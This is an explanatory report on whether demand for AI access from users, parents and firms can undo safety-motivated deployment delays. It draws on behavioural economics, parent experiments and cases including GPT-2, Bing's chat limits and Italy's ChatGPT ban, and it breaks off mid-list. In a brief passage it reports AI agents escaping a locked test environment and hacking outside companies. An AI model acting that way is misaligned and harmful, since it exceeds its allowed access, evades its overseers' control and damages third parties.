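# Public and business demand for AI access as an obstacle to safety delays

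## How demand for access could defeat a safety delay

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to an older model, GPT-4o. Thousands of users protested, and within days the company gave GPT-4o back to paying customers.

Safety was not the stated reason for the removal. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, records that OpenAI presented the switch as technological progress. But the speed of the reversal bears on a question in AI governance: whether a developer or a government could keep an AI system away from people who want it, if it came to believe that the system was dangerous. A deployment delay is any decision to postpone or limit access to an AI system for safety reasons. Adoption pressure is demand for access, from users, firms and institutions, that raises the cost of such a decision. The claim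 is that adoption pressure can make deployment delays impossible to sustain. It is a hypothesis, and it has four links:

1. People and firms fear falling behind others who use AI.
2. The fear becomes demand for access.
3. The demand reaches someone with the power to end the delay.
4. That decision-maker gives way.

### Where the chain can break

The first link fails if people want a system for some reason other than fear of falling behind, most obviously because it is useful. Demand might then be just as strong, but calming the fear would not reduce it. The link also fails if a delay applies to everyone at once, because then nobody falls behind.

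Fear need not turn into demand for access, either. A worried person can ask for the competition to stop, and some people ask for both. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, told some parents of teenagers about evidence that unrestricted AI use harms learning. The parents' willingness to pay for an AI subscription hardly changed, but more of them said they would prefer that no student use AI. A politician who asked these parents what policy they wanted would therefore learn something quite different from a company that tracked what they bought.

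The third link requires demand to reach and influence whoever controls the delay. Customers can reduce a company's revenue by cancelling subscriptions, and a trade association can get a meeting with a minister, but people with neither money nor organisation may want access badly and have no effect. Complaints to the developer will also not undo a withdrawal that a government has ordered. Nor can people protest against a delay they have not heard of. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported in November on a delay that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, had just made public. If outsiders did not know of the delay before then, customers could not have objected to it.

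Evidence for the fourth link is the hardest to get. A decision-maker can lose money and customers, put up with bad press, and still keep the delay in place. A delay that ends soon after a protest may have been about to end anyway. In most cases the people in charge don't explain their decisions directly, but some do. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that suddenly removing models users depended on in their work "was a mistake".

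The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its four links. If each link held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, the chain would hold in about two out of five. The links are probably not independent, but the calculation is still a reason not to treat good evidence of fear and demand as evidence that anyone gave way.

### Taking away and holding back

Deployment delays come in three forms. In a staged release, a developer gives access to selected groups first and to others later. In a withdrawal, a developer removes a system that people already use. In a pause, one developer or several together stop training or releasing more capable systems. OpenAI paused by itself in 2026, after its AI agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Altman said the incident forced the company to stop training its own models for a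 time, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three American state laws on AI safety called on all the leading laboratories to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing their work.

A withdrawal may be harder to sustain than a pause, because it takes away a model people already have, while a pause withholds one they have never seen. People often demand much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which behavioural economists call the endowment effect. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe an experiment with 77 students at Simon Fraser University. One group, the sellers, received coffee mugs and stated the price at which they would sell them. A second group, the choosers, stated the sum of money they would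 accept instead of a mug. Both groups faced the same decision, since each student would go home with either a mug or cash, but the median seller wanted $7.12 and the median chooser $3.12. On this analogy, users who lose a model are like the sellers, and users waiting for the next one are at most like the choosers.

The same article reports a second study, of electricity supply, which is closer to an online service. Researchers asked California customers to choose among combinations of price and reliability. Among those with reliable supply, 60.2 percent ranked their existing arrangement first, and only 5.7 percent preferred the unreliable service at a 30 percent discount. Customers with the unreliable service liked theirs almost as much: 58.3 percent ranked it first, and 5.8 percent chose better service at a 30 percent higher price. So a preference for the status quo could help sustain a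 pause as well as obstruct a withdrawal of access. Kahneman and colleagues concede that people with frequent outages might have learned to cope with them. If so, people might also learn to cope with a pause.

Not everyone accepts that loss aversion explains these results. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021) recounts how David Gal, a marketing researcher, ran mug studies of this type, noticed that his subjects mostly did not care about the mugs, and came to suspect inertia instead. Other researchers have found that losses weigh more than gains in some settings but not in others. If inertia is the explanation, users whose AI model is withdrawn should move to the replacement with little protest, whereas users who feel the loss should resist. A mug handed out minutes earlier is also a poor stand-in for a tool that somebody works with all day. Losing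 such a tool carries a switching cost (what a user loses by moving to another product or doing without), which may grow with use as the user's own skills fade, according to the model in Lambiotte's *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026).

Pausing also gets harder over time. People can guess what the next system will offer from what the last one did, and investors do. The essay *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that the financial incentive to continue will be intense by the time AI nears human ability, and that industry lobbyists will resist stopping. On that view, the most important pauses would also face the most pressure.

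A staged release falls between the other two forms. The people left out don't lose any access they already had, but they can see others using a system that they can't use yet.

### Three reasons to want access

Watching others in this way produces the first source of demand, the fear of falling behind them. In experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues, parents would pay over 60 percent more for an AI subscription when 80 percent of other teenagers used AI than when 20 percent did. People are in a collective trap when each prefers to use a product because others do, though many would prefer that nobody used it.

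People who depend on a model or are attached to it would want it back even if no one else had it. A novelist, for example, might have spent a year learning its habits or come to treat it as a friend. Lai found both reasons in posts about GPT-4o, where some users had built their work around the model and others mourned it as a companion.

The third source of demand is defence. A bank may want a model that finds flaws in software because criminals or a hostile state may already have one. After OpenAI's agents broke into two other companies, any firm with a network had some reason to want equally capable AI to defend itself. This demand is awkward for a cautious developer because the people asking for access also cite safety as their reason.

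A delay that applies to everyone removes the reason to fear relative loss. It does not help the novelist, though longer notice or a good substitute might. It helps the bank only if it also binds the attackers, who are the least likely to comply. Only fear of relative loss starts at the first link of the four-link chain. Attachment and defence enter at the second, as demand that does not depend on fear of falling behind. If either led to a reversal, that would show that demand can end a delay, but not that a race among users ended it.

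### Why one person's use raises another's demand

Two easily confused economic ideas explain why demand can grow as more people adopt a product. The first is the network effect. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives the example of a telephone, which is worth more to its owner when more households have one. In the paper's model, a consumer is willing to pay *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is what the product alone is worth to that person, *y* is the number of users the person expects it to have, and *v* rises with *y*, but by less with each additional user.

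Katz and Shapiro show that the same costs and tastes can support several outcomes, depending on what consumers expect. If consumers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. The model is about competing sellers, not safety, but a delay could plausibly work the same way. Firms that expect a restriction to collapse have reason to prepare for the product and lobby for it, which makes the collapse more likely, while firms that expect the restriction to hold may make other plans.

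The second idea is the positional good, the economist Fred Hirsch's term for a good whose value depends heavily on what others have. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) reports that most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where the neighbours have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where the neighbours have 6,000. With holidays, most prefer the larger amount, choosing four weeks where others get six over two weeks where others get one. The result for housing is an arms race in which everyone spends more and nobody improves their relative position. Frank attributes this mainly to the fact that many rewards depend on rank, rather than to envy. For example, a family that spends less on housing than its community does may have to send its children to worse schools.

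The two ideas have opposite implications for welfare. Each new telephone subscriber makes the others better off, whereas each larger house makes the neighbours' houses feel smaller. But demand rises with adoption in both cases, so an observer cannot tell from rising demand which effect is at work. Asking people whether they would prefer a world in which nobody had the product helps to distinguish them. Few telephone owners would say yes. AI could easily have both effects, with a shared coding assistant being more like the telephone and a tool for winning university places more like the larger house.

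The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond to a worsening service. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A parent unhappy with a school, for example, can move the child to another school or go to the school board. Users of GPT-4o did both. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported lost customers as well as complaints. Research on online platforms that Lai reviews suggests that collective protest becomes more likely when users find it hard to leave and have few ways to be heard.

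When customers leave because of a safety delay, the developer loses revenue, which adds to the pressure to end the delay. It also loses the people most likely to complain, which reduces that pressure. If those customers move to a rival's system of similar power, or to an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, so its developer cannot withdraw the copies), the delay stays in force but protects nobody. The four-link chain does not cover this kind of failure, because no decision-maker has given way.

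### Pressure from users and rivalry between developers

User demand is only one of the forces against a delay. Laboratories also race one another in what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stopped. States race too, which the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* attributes to governments' fear of dependence and inferiority and to armed forces' fear of surprise. Those fears do not depend on public demand for chatbots.

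People inside the laboratories stress the rivalry between developers. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the American government to help build the means to slow development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) describes their concern as intense competitive pressure combined with AI progress that automation is speeding up. This concern is mainly about other developers, and it involves customers only because developers compete for them.

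But developers do compete for customers, so customer demand can intensify the race between them. Suppose a laboratory holds back a model for six months. Some of its business customers, afraid that their own competitors already have something better, move to another supplier. Their fees help to pay for that supplier's next training run. The first laboratory's managers now face a rival's growing lead as well as falling revenue. They may shorten the delay and cite only competition, even if nobody petitioned them to release the model. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that firms' spending on data centres follows a similar logic, with each company investing because the others do, even where the investment itself will not be profitable. This extends their argument beyond their experiments, which tested parents.

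Users may accept a lasting delay if they get notice, substitutes or a refund, but rival laboratories and states need some assurance that the others have stopped too. The Australian Institute of International Affairs doubts that Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it.

### Five questions for each case

Reversals make news, and delays that hold often do not, so a list of famous cases will tend to make demand look stronger than it is. To judge whether demand ended a particular delay, or failed to, one has to ask:

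1. What was delayed? A model that people already used, one that only some could use, and one that nobody outside the developer had seen should meet different resistance. The reason also matters, since a product change is at best indirect evidence about a safety measure.
2. Who objected? Consumers, businesses, banks and governments want access for different reasons and have unequal power to get it.
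3. By what channel did they press? They might have cancelled subscriptions, campaigned in public, lobbied officials, or gone round the restriction altogether.
4. What changed? Full restoration is a different result from access for paying customers only, a later deadline or a promise of more notice next time.
5. What else could explain the change? The developer may have fixed the fault or found more computing capacity, a rival may have released something similar, a court or ministry may have acted, or the delay may have run to its planned end.

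## An experiment with parents who would ban AI in schools but still buy it

Parents of teenagers are a good group for testing the first two links of the chain, from fear of falling behind to demand for access. They often decide whether a child gets a paid AI subscription, and they care about both this year's grades and what the child will be able to do as an adult. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of eight experiments with such parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The two main experiments, run in spring 2025, had a total of 1,992 participants, all with at least one child aged 13 to 18.

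### How the researchers measured demand

Each parent named the most they would pay for a three-month subscription to Claude Pro, a paid plan for Anthropic's chatbot, for their teenager to use on schoolwork. The subscription was worth $60. One participant in a hundred actually received either the subscription or money, depending on their answer. A computer drew a random sum, and the parent got the subscription if their figure was higher than that sum and the money if it wasn't.

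Under this rule, respondents can't gain by overstating or understating what the subscription is worth to them. Suppose it is worth $25 to a parent. If they say $40 and the computer draws $30, they get the subscription instead of $30. If they say $10 and the computer draws $15, they get $15 instead of the subscription. The rule is hard to grasp at first, and only 49.9 percent of respondents passed the comprehension question required to continue.

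Each parent gave four figures, one for each scenario in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI tools. In the first experiment, all 993 parents read that AI improves writing and language work while students are using it. The researchers randomly chose 482 of them to also read a warning that high-school students who had learned with AI scored nearly 20 percent lower in quantitative reasoning when they later took a test without it.

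*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment behind the warning, a field study of nearly 1,000 students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had no AI. A summary of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that performance during practice improved by 48 percent with GPT Base and 127 percent with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the tools away, the GPT Base students did 17 percent worse than the control group, while GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of the harm. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students with GPT Base had copied its answers, including flawed ones, and misjudged how much they had learned. The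 warning to parents rounded the 17 percent up and, as printed, does not mention that GPT Tutor's design avoided most of the harm.

### What parents would pay and what they wanted

Parents offered $1.83 more for every ten percentage points of additional peer use. The average offer was close to $23, and the fitted offer rose from about $17 when 20 percent of teenagers used AI to about $28 when 80 percent did, an increase of about $11, or more than 60 percent. Peer use clearly affected offers, but parents offered most of the $28 even at 20 percent peer use, and the scenarios explain only about 5 percent of the variation in offers.

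Before the warning, both groups of parents thought on average that learning with AI raised students' scores. Afterwards, the warned parents thought on average that it lowered them. The warning reduced their estimate of the effect by nearly 16 percentage points, or 0.43 standard deviations, relative to the other group.

Yet the warned parents offered only $0.36 less for the subscription. If the warning had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four (p = 0.747). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of $2.55 to a rise of $1.83, so the warning may have had a modest effect but probably not a large one.

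The warning did change the rule that parents wanted for everyone. When asked whether they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools, 57 percent of the warned parents said yes, compared with 44 percent of the others. Nearly half the sample, 458 parents, wanted this ban even though their own teenager used AI at least rarely, and the researchers asked them a follow-up question.

When the researchers asked these parents why, about 20 percent gave answers about non-users falling behind, the most common category. Others wrote that they allowed AI only within limits or outside schoolwork, or that they could not control it. Bursztyn and colleagues treat the 20 percent as a lower bound because short written answers measure motives imprecisely. But their category is broad. It includes a parent who thought a teenager should know how to use AI because it is now so common, and who may have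 been thinking more about preparation for adult life than about falling behind.

The finding that a warning leaves demand unchanged also depends on what else parents read. In the second main experiment, 999 parents read nothing about AI's benefits for writing, and the same warning cut the average offer by $4.22, or nearly a fifth. By the working paper's estimates, the cut was about $2 when 20 percent of peers used AI and about $6 when 80 percent did. The economists suggest that parents think less about falling behind when nobody reminds them of AI's short-run benefits. In a later experiment, they added a policy report's warning that the risks of AI in education may come to outweigh the benefits, which also lowered offers. In both experiments, though, warned parents still offered more when more peers used AI.

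Parents who fill in four boxes side by side might raise their offers because they guess that the numbers ought to go up. To check this, the researchers showed each of 186 parents only one scenario. Parents offered an average of $17.98 in the 20 percent scenario and $26.02 in the 80 percent scenario. This 45 percent rise was smaller than in the main experiment but still substantial.

### Pressure or persuasion

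Parents' offers could also rise because they take other families' use of AI as a sign that it works, just as a diner may infer from a full restaurant that the food is good. Economists call this social learning. If it explained the results, accurate information about AI would correct any mistake, whereas information cannot remove a disadvantage a child faces because other children use AI.

Parents who learned in this way should rate the product more highly and support a ban less as its use spreads. Two experiments tested this. In one, 200 parents imagined that either 20 or 80 percent of teenagers used AI, and support for a ban was 2 points higher among those who imagined 80 percent. In the other, 674 parents read a true figure from an earlier survey, either 40 or 80 percent. Parents who read the higher figure raised their estimate of local use by 15 points more than those who read the lower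 one. But they rated Claude Pro only 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale, and their support for a ban was only 3 points lower. Both differences could easily be due to chance. They also did not rate AI literacy as significantly more important for their child's future.

This is fairly good evidence that social learning is not the main cause, though it may play a small part. With 200 parents, the confidence interval for ban support runs from 11 points lower to 16 points higher. The larger experiment did not measure what parents would pay, so it could not show offers rising while the same people's opinion of the product did not change. Answers to questions at the end of the smaller experiment support social pressure more directly. Most parents said that a child without AI would be at a disadvantage, and that they would not let their own child use it if classmates did not.

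### A worked game

A small game with invented numbers shows how parents could behave like this without being confused. Suppose a child who uses AI when others don't gets ahead, which is worth 3 to the parent. A child who goes without it when others use it falls behind, which is worth −4. If all families make the same choice, nobody's rank changes. Using AI also erodes the child's skills in the long run, which is worth −2 whatever other families do.

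| | Others abstain | Others use AI |
|---|---|---|
| This family abstains | 0 | −4 |
| This family uses AI | 3 − 2 = 1 | −2 |
| Advantage of using AI | 1 | 2 |

A family does better by using AI whatever the others do, and the advantage grows from 1 to 2 when the others use it, just as offers rose in the experiment. So every family uses AI and ends at −2, when they could all have had 0 if none had used it. This is a collective trap with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The gain from using AI is in rank, as with Frank's larger houses, so it disappears when everyone uses AI.

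Suppose a warning persuades parents that the long-run cost is 2.5. If everyone uses AI, they all end up at −2.5, so parents have more reason to want a ban. The advantage of using AI shrinks to 0.5 if others abstain and 1.5 if they don't, so parents should be willing to pay less for it. In the first main experiment, a warning increased support for a ban but did not reduce what parents would pay. If the cost rose to between 3 and 4, each family would want to do whatever the others did, and believable promises to abstain would be enough to keep them all from using AI. Above 4, families would give up AI without any agreement.

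Bursztyn and colleagues avoid the prediction that parents will pay less by adding an assumption to their own model. In simplified notation, a parent's willingness to pay is

WTP = *S*(*X*) + *β* *L*(*X*, *δ*)

where *X* is AI use among all students, *S* is the short-run gain from using it instead of abstaining, *δ* is the skill that users lose, *L* is the resulting long-run loss (a negative number) and *β* is the weight the parent gives to the future. The extra assumption is that a child's skills are worth more when other people are skilled too, for instance because colleagues learn from one another. A parent who hears that *δ* is larger then expects their own child to lose more, which lowers willingness to pay. The parent also expects everybody else's children to lose skills, which makes their own child's skills less valuable and so less costly to give up. That raises willingness to pay,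 and the two effects can cancel out.

In the model, demand can stay the same after a warning, but it doesn't have to. The economists also argue that demand holds up as long as short-run competition outweighs parents' other concerns. That explains why parents would still choose AI, but not why they would pay the same price for it. There may be simpler explanations, such as parents giving little weight to a distant loss or expecting their own child to use AI more sensibly than the students in Turkey did.

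### Payments to quit TikTok and Instagram

Three of the five economists had earlier studied this kind of trap in social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first if they quit alone and then if the researchers had also offered other participating students at their university money to quit. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to have the accounts of all participating students deactivated, including their own.

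| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others also have an offer | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

A standard estimate of the benefit to consumers would use only the $55 and the $47, which would imply that users are better off with the platforms. In the paper's framework, the payment a user needs to quit alone equals the value to them of the platform existing, minus the value of being a non-user while others stay on it. The average TikTok user needs $55 to quit alone and values the platform's existence at −$24, so being the only one left out must be worth −$79. Students who did not use TikTok would pay $65 on average to get the others off it, which suggests that the −$79 figure is about the right size.

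The Instagram result is weaker. About 46 percent of its users would pay for everyone to quit, compared with 60 percent of TikTok users, and the median Instagram user would want about $10 to accept this outcome. The researchers also tried the procedure on map apps, whose non-users have little reason to feel left out, and users put a positive value on the apps' existence. This makes it less likely that the questions themselves biased people towards negative answers.

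No mass deactivation took place, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. In the Instagram study, participants put the chance of reaching that share at about 45 percent. The sample was also self-selected, since only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part.

The parents' study had no equivalent of the payment for everyone to quit. It asked parents a yes-or-no question about a ban, with no money at stake, so the evidence of a trap is weaker for AI than for TikTok. The most relevant result on the pace of new releases comes from a small survey in the social media paper, in which 91 percent of iPhone owners said they would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. They had nothing at stake in answering, but the result suggests that people can buy a product and still want its maker to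 slow down.

### How far the result reaches

The parents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first experiment, 94.5 percent of them used AI tools themselves, and the researchers kept only those who understood the bidding rule. Families who rarely go online might respond differently.

The ban question also offered parents no middle option, though many seem to want one. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) analyses national survey data in which 57.6 percent of parents of middle and high school students wanted materials on responsible AI use in all classes. Another of the experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues also suggests this. Of the 202 parents it asked about two education products, 56 percent would ban an app that solves maths problems, but only 39 percent would ban a structured tutor. Their offers rose with peer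 use at a similar rate for both products, so better design may make a product more acceptable without reducing the pressure to buy it.

The peer rates were hypothetical. The researchers had told parents that only the scenario closest to the real rate would count towards a prize. The real rate was above 70 percent in almost every region, so the 80 percent answer nearly always counted, although parents considered all four scenarios likely. The low scenarios are the most relevant to a deployment delay, because a model that a developer withholds from everyone has no users. Extending the fitted line to zero peer use gives an offer of about $14, roughly half the offer at 80 percent. This goes beyond the data, but it suggests that a delay for everyone would reduce demand without ending it.

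School is also an unusually competitive setting. Grades and university places depend partly on rank, whereas a firm that uses AI to cut its electricity bill benefits even if every other firm does the same. The parents were also bidding for a product already on sale. Nobody had delayed it, and no company or government had to respond to their demand. The experiments therefore support the first two links of the chain, at least for schooling, but provide no evidence on whether demand reaches decision-makers or leads them to yield.

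### Why a rule for everyone could work better than a warning

A warning makes a parent expect more long-term harm from AI, but the parent still has to choose while other families keep using it. Unless the warning is very strong, using AI remains the parent's best choice. In the game, a rule that binds all families raises everyone's payoff from −2 to 0, so it is consistent for a parent to buy the subscription and vote for the ban.

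However, families have to obey the rule. Once other families abstain, a family that cheats gains 1. If most of them cheat, those that obey are left at −4, which is worse than having no rule. Voluntary agreements have the same weakness. In their policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) still see promise in such agreements for students who want to spend less time on social media, and some of these researchers have founded a company, Nomo, to organise collective breaks. They leave open whether many people will join. They also think that shutting down social media would be unrealistic and probably undesirable, since many users value it. A ban on AI in schools would meet opposition too, since 43 percent of the parents who read the warning did not want one.

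This suggests that if an AI developer published evidence of danger and left customers to decide, demand would fall only somewhat, though the same evidence might increase support for a law. A delay that covered every developer would be more likely to last than one developer's pause, if people kept supporting it once it applied to them. The experiments with parents cannot show whether they would. Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed school principals across the United States and found that AI policies had lagged behind AI use, so many of the parents who wanted a ban had probably never lived with one.

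## Early restrictions: GPT-2, Google's chatbot, Bing and Italy's ChatGPT ban

Only cases in which someone withheld or restricted an AI system can show whether demand reaches the people who control a delay, and whether they give way. The earliest well-documented cases date from 2019 to 2023. OpenAI withheld its text generator GPT-2, Google kept a chatbot mostly internal, Microsoft limited the length of users' conversations with Bing, and an Italian regulator forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for four weeks. They acted out of concern about fake news, wrong or hostile answers, and the misuse of personal data, not fear of catastrophe.

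### GPT-2, a delay that ran its course

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It had learned from the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a passage coherently for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would not release the full model because people could use it to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text, such as misleading news articles and spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead, and also withheld the training data and the training code.

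OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI had not originally planned to release GPT-2 gradually. MIT Technology Review dates the change to May 2019, when OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release. The public already had a version with 124 million parameters, and OpenAI added one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. Selected research institutions could study the larger versions before the public got them. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) reported that day. Anthropic later used a much more restricted form of staged release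 for Claude Mythos Preview.

Most of the objectors were AI researchers. Some thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, since forgers had long had tools like Photoshop. Others complained that they could not check OpenAI's results or look for the model's faults without access to it. OpenAI also had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, replied that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

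Demand was one factor in OpenAI's decision to release the 355-million-parameter model. OpenAI said it had considered "the strength of demand for the models for beneficial purposes", along with how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, what experts advised, and how soon others might publish something similar. Replication seems to have mattered more than demand, since OpenAI said separately that many groups could already train a model of this size and that this had influenced its decision.

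By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the large versions of a similar system. But OpenAI could not make every developer do the same. Later that month two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

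OpenAI kept to its schedule, though it could now have dropped the delay as pointless. In November it acknowledged that other developers had released larger models since August, and said it had continued in order to give the field an example of a complete staged release. The evidence it had gathered was mixed. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low a rate to rely on alone.

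The delay probably lasted because there was little pressure to end it. The public had never used the full model, so nobody had built their work around it. Curious people could try the smaller versions on a website set up by a programmer, Adam King. OpenAI sold no subscriptions to GPT-2, so critics could complain (what Hirschman calls "voice") but could not take their business elsewhere ("exit"). No rival was taking a market from OpenAI during the delay. GPT-2 is good evidence that a developer can complete a planned delay, but only under conditions that largely disappeared once chatbots became a business.

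A developer that restricts access also has to keep control of the model's files. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before releasing the model's weights, which would let anyone download and run it. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later. Stability AI could then no longer decide who got the model, even though it had not given in to pressure to release it.

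### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. In August 2022 it began letting small groups of people in the United States try the model in an app called AI Test Kitchen. The app limited them to a few set activities, and Google warned that the model could still give inaccurate or offensive replies. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people signed up within five days.

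At a staff meeting that December, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, replied that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's, so it had to move more cautiously. LaMDA is therefore an imperfect example of a safety delay, since Dean's reason was to protect the company's reputation rather than the public. Google still announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. On 21 March it began admitting people in the United States and the United Kingdom from a waiting list.

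Few people who wanted a chatbot had reason to demand LaMDA, which they had never used, when they could open ChatGPT. Google worried more about its search engine, which brought in most of its revenue. The day after Google announced Bard, Microsoft (2023) launched a version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI would change every category of software, starting with the largest, search.

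User demand and fear of a rival are hard to separate in Google's case because demand made OpenAI a threat. Google would have had little to fear if nobody had used ChatGPT, and it might have felt less hurry if millions of people had taken up a chatbot from a university with no interest in the search business. Users pressured Google without asking it for anything, because their use of ChatGPT showed that they might take their searches elsewhere.

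The dates alone cannot prove that ChatGPT caused Bard's launch, because Google had already begun to widen access to LaMDA and might have released a chatbot in 2023 anyway. Google also remained somewhat cautious, labelling Bard an experiment and admitting users gradually. Investors responded to errors as well as speed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for Bard was found to contain a factual error about a space telescope.

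### Microsoft's limits on Bing conversations

Microsoft first opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers. Within days, some of them published hostile or confused replies from the chatbot. It told a Washington Post reporter that it felt "betrayed and angry" (Prakash, 2023).

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a Microsoft post about the first week, the Bing team linked the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. The team thought that long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. On 17 February, in a second post with the same main title, Microsoft limited testers to 5 turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that testers had noticed a third restriction, which stopped the chatbot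 from discussing itself.

By Microsoft's figures, the limits affected few people. The vast majority of testers found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1 percent of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. But some users who had long conversations had grown fond of the chatbot's erratic persona, which they knew by its internal code name, Sydney. PiunikaWeb (2023) reported a #FreeSydney campaign on Twitter and Reddit and a petition to bring the original back. It also reported that other users found the chatbot's behaviour unsettling and opposed a reversal.

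Microsoft began to relax the limits four days after imposing them. In *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft's Bing team wrote that many testers had asked for longer chats, and that it intended to bring them back and was working out how to do so responsibly. Microsoft first allowed one extra turn per session. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*, Digital Trends (2023), Neowin (2023) and OnMSFT (2023) reported further increases in March, and Microsoft's release notes record the last increase covered here.

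| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 |
| 28 March | 20 | 200 |
| Later | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft cited the complaints when it announced the first increase in Bing's chat limits. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* described a backlash on social media. But Microsoft had already said on 17 February, in the post that introduced the limits, that it would look into raising them, so some increase was likely anyway. When Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi announced the increase of 8 March, he said that engineers' steady progress on quality had given the company the confidence to expand.

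That explanation can be partly checked against the turn limits. Until 13 March the limit stayed below 15 turns, so Microsoft could give testers more turns without returning to the length at which conversations had gone wrong. The limit then reached 15, and on 28 March it rose further. Either the engineers had made long conversations more reliable by then, or Microsoft had decided to tolerate more odd replies. Microsoft's April account of its safety measures, *The new Bing* (2023), still listed a limit on turns as a remedy for what it called "conversational drift". In early March Microsoft had also made the chatbot less restrained, saying that some of its replies had been unnecessarily constrained.

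The complaints therefore probably sped up a relaxation that Microsoft already had in mind. Testers complained because they wanted to search more effectively or missed Sydney, with no obvious fear of falling behind, so their demand belongs at the second link of the chain. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to listen, since it was trying to win users from Google.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

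On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, announced an order against ChatGPT. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) reports that the Garante said OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection and storage of personal data to train its models. The Garante also objected that OpenAI exposed minors to unsuitable answers by not checking users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. The order concerned privacy and minors, not catastrophic risk. OpenAI responded by cutting off users in Italy.

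In April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do to return. Most of the conditions had a deadline of 30 April. OpenAI had to:

- explain publicly how it processed personal data
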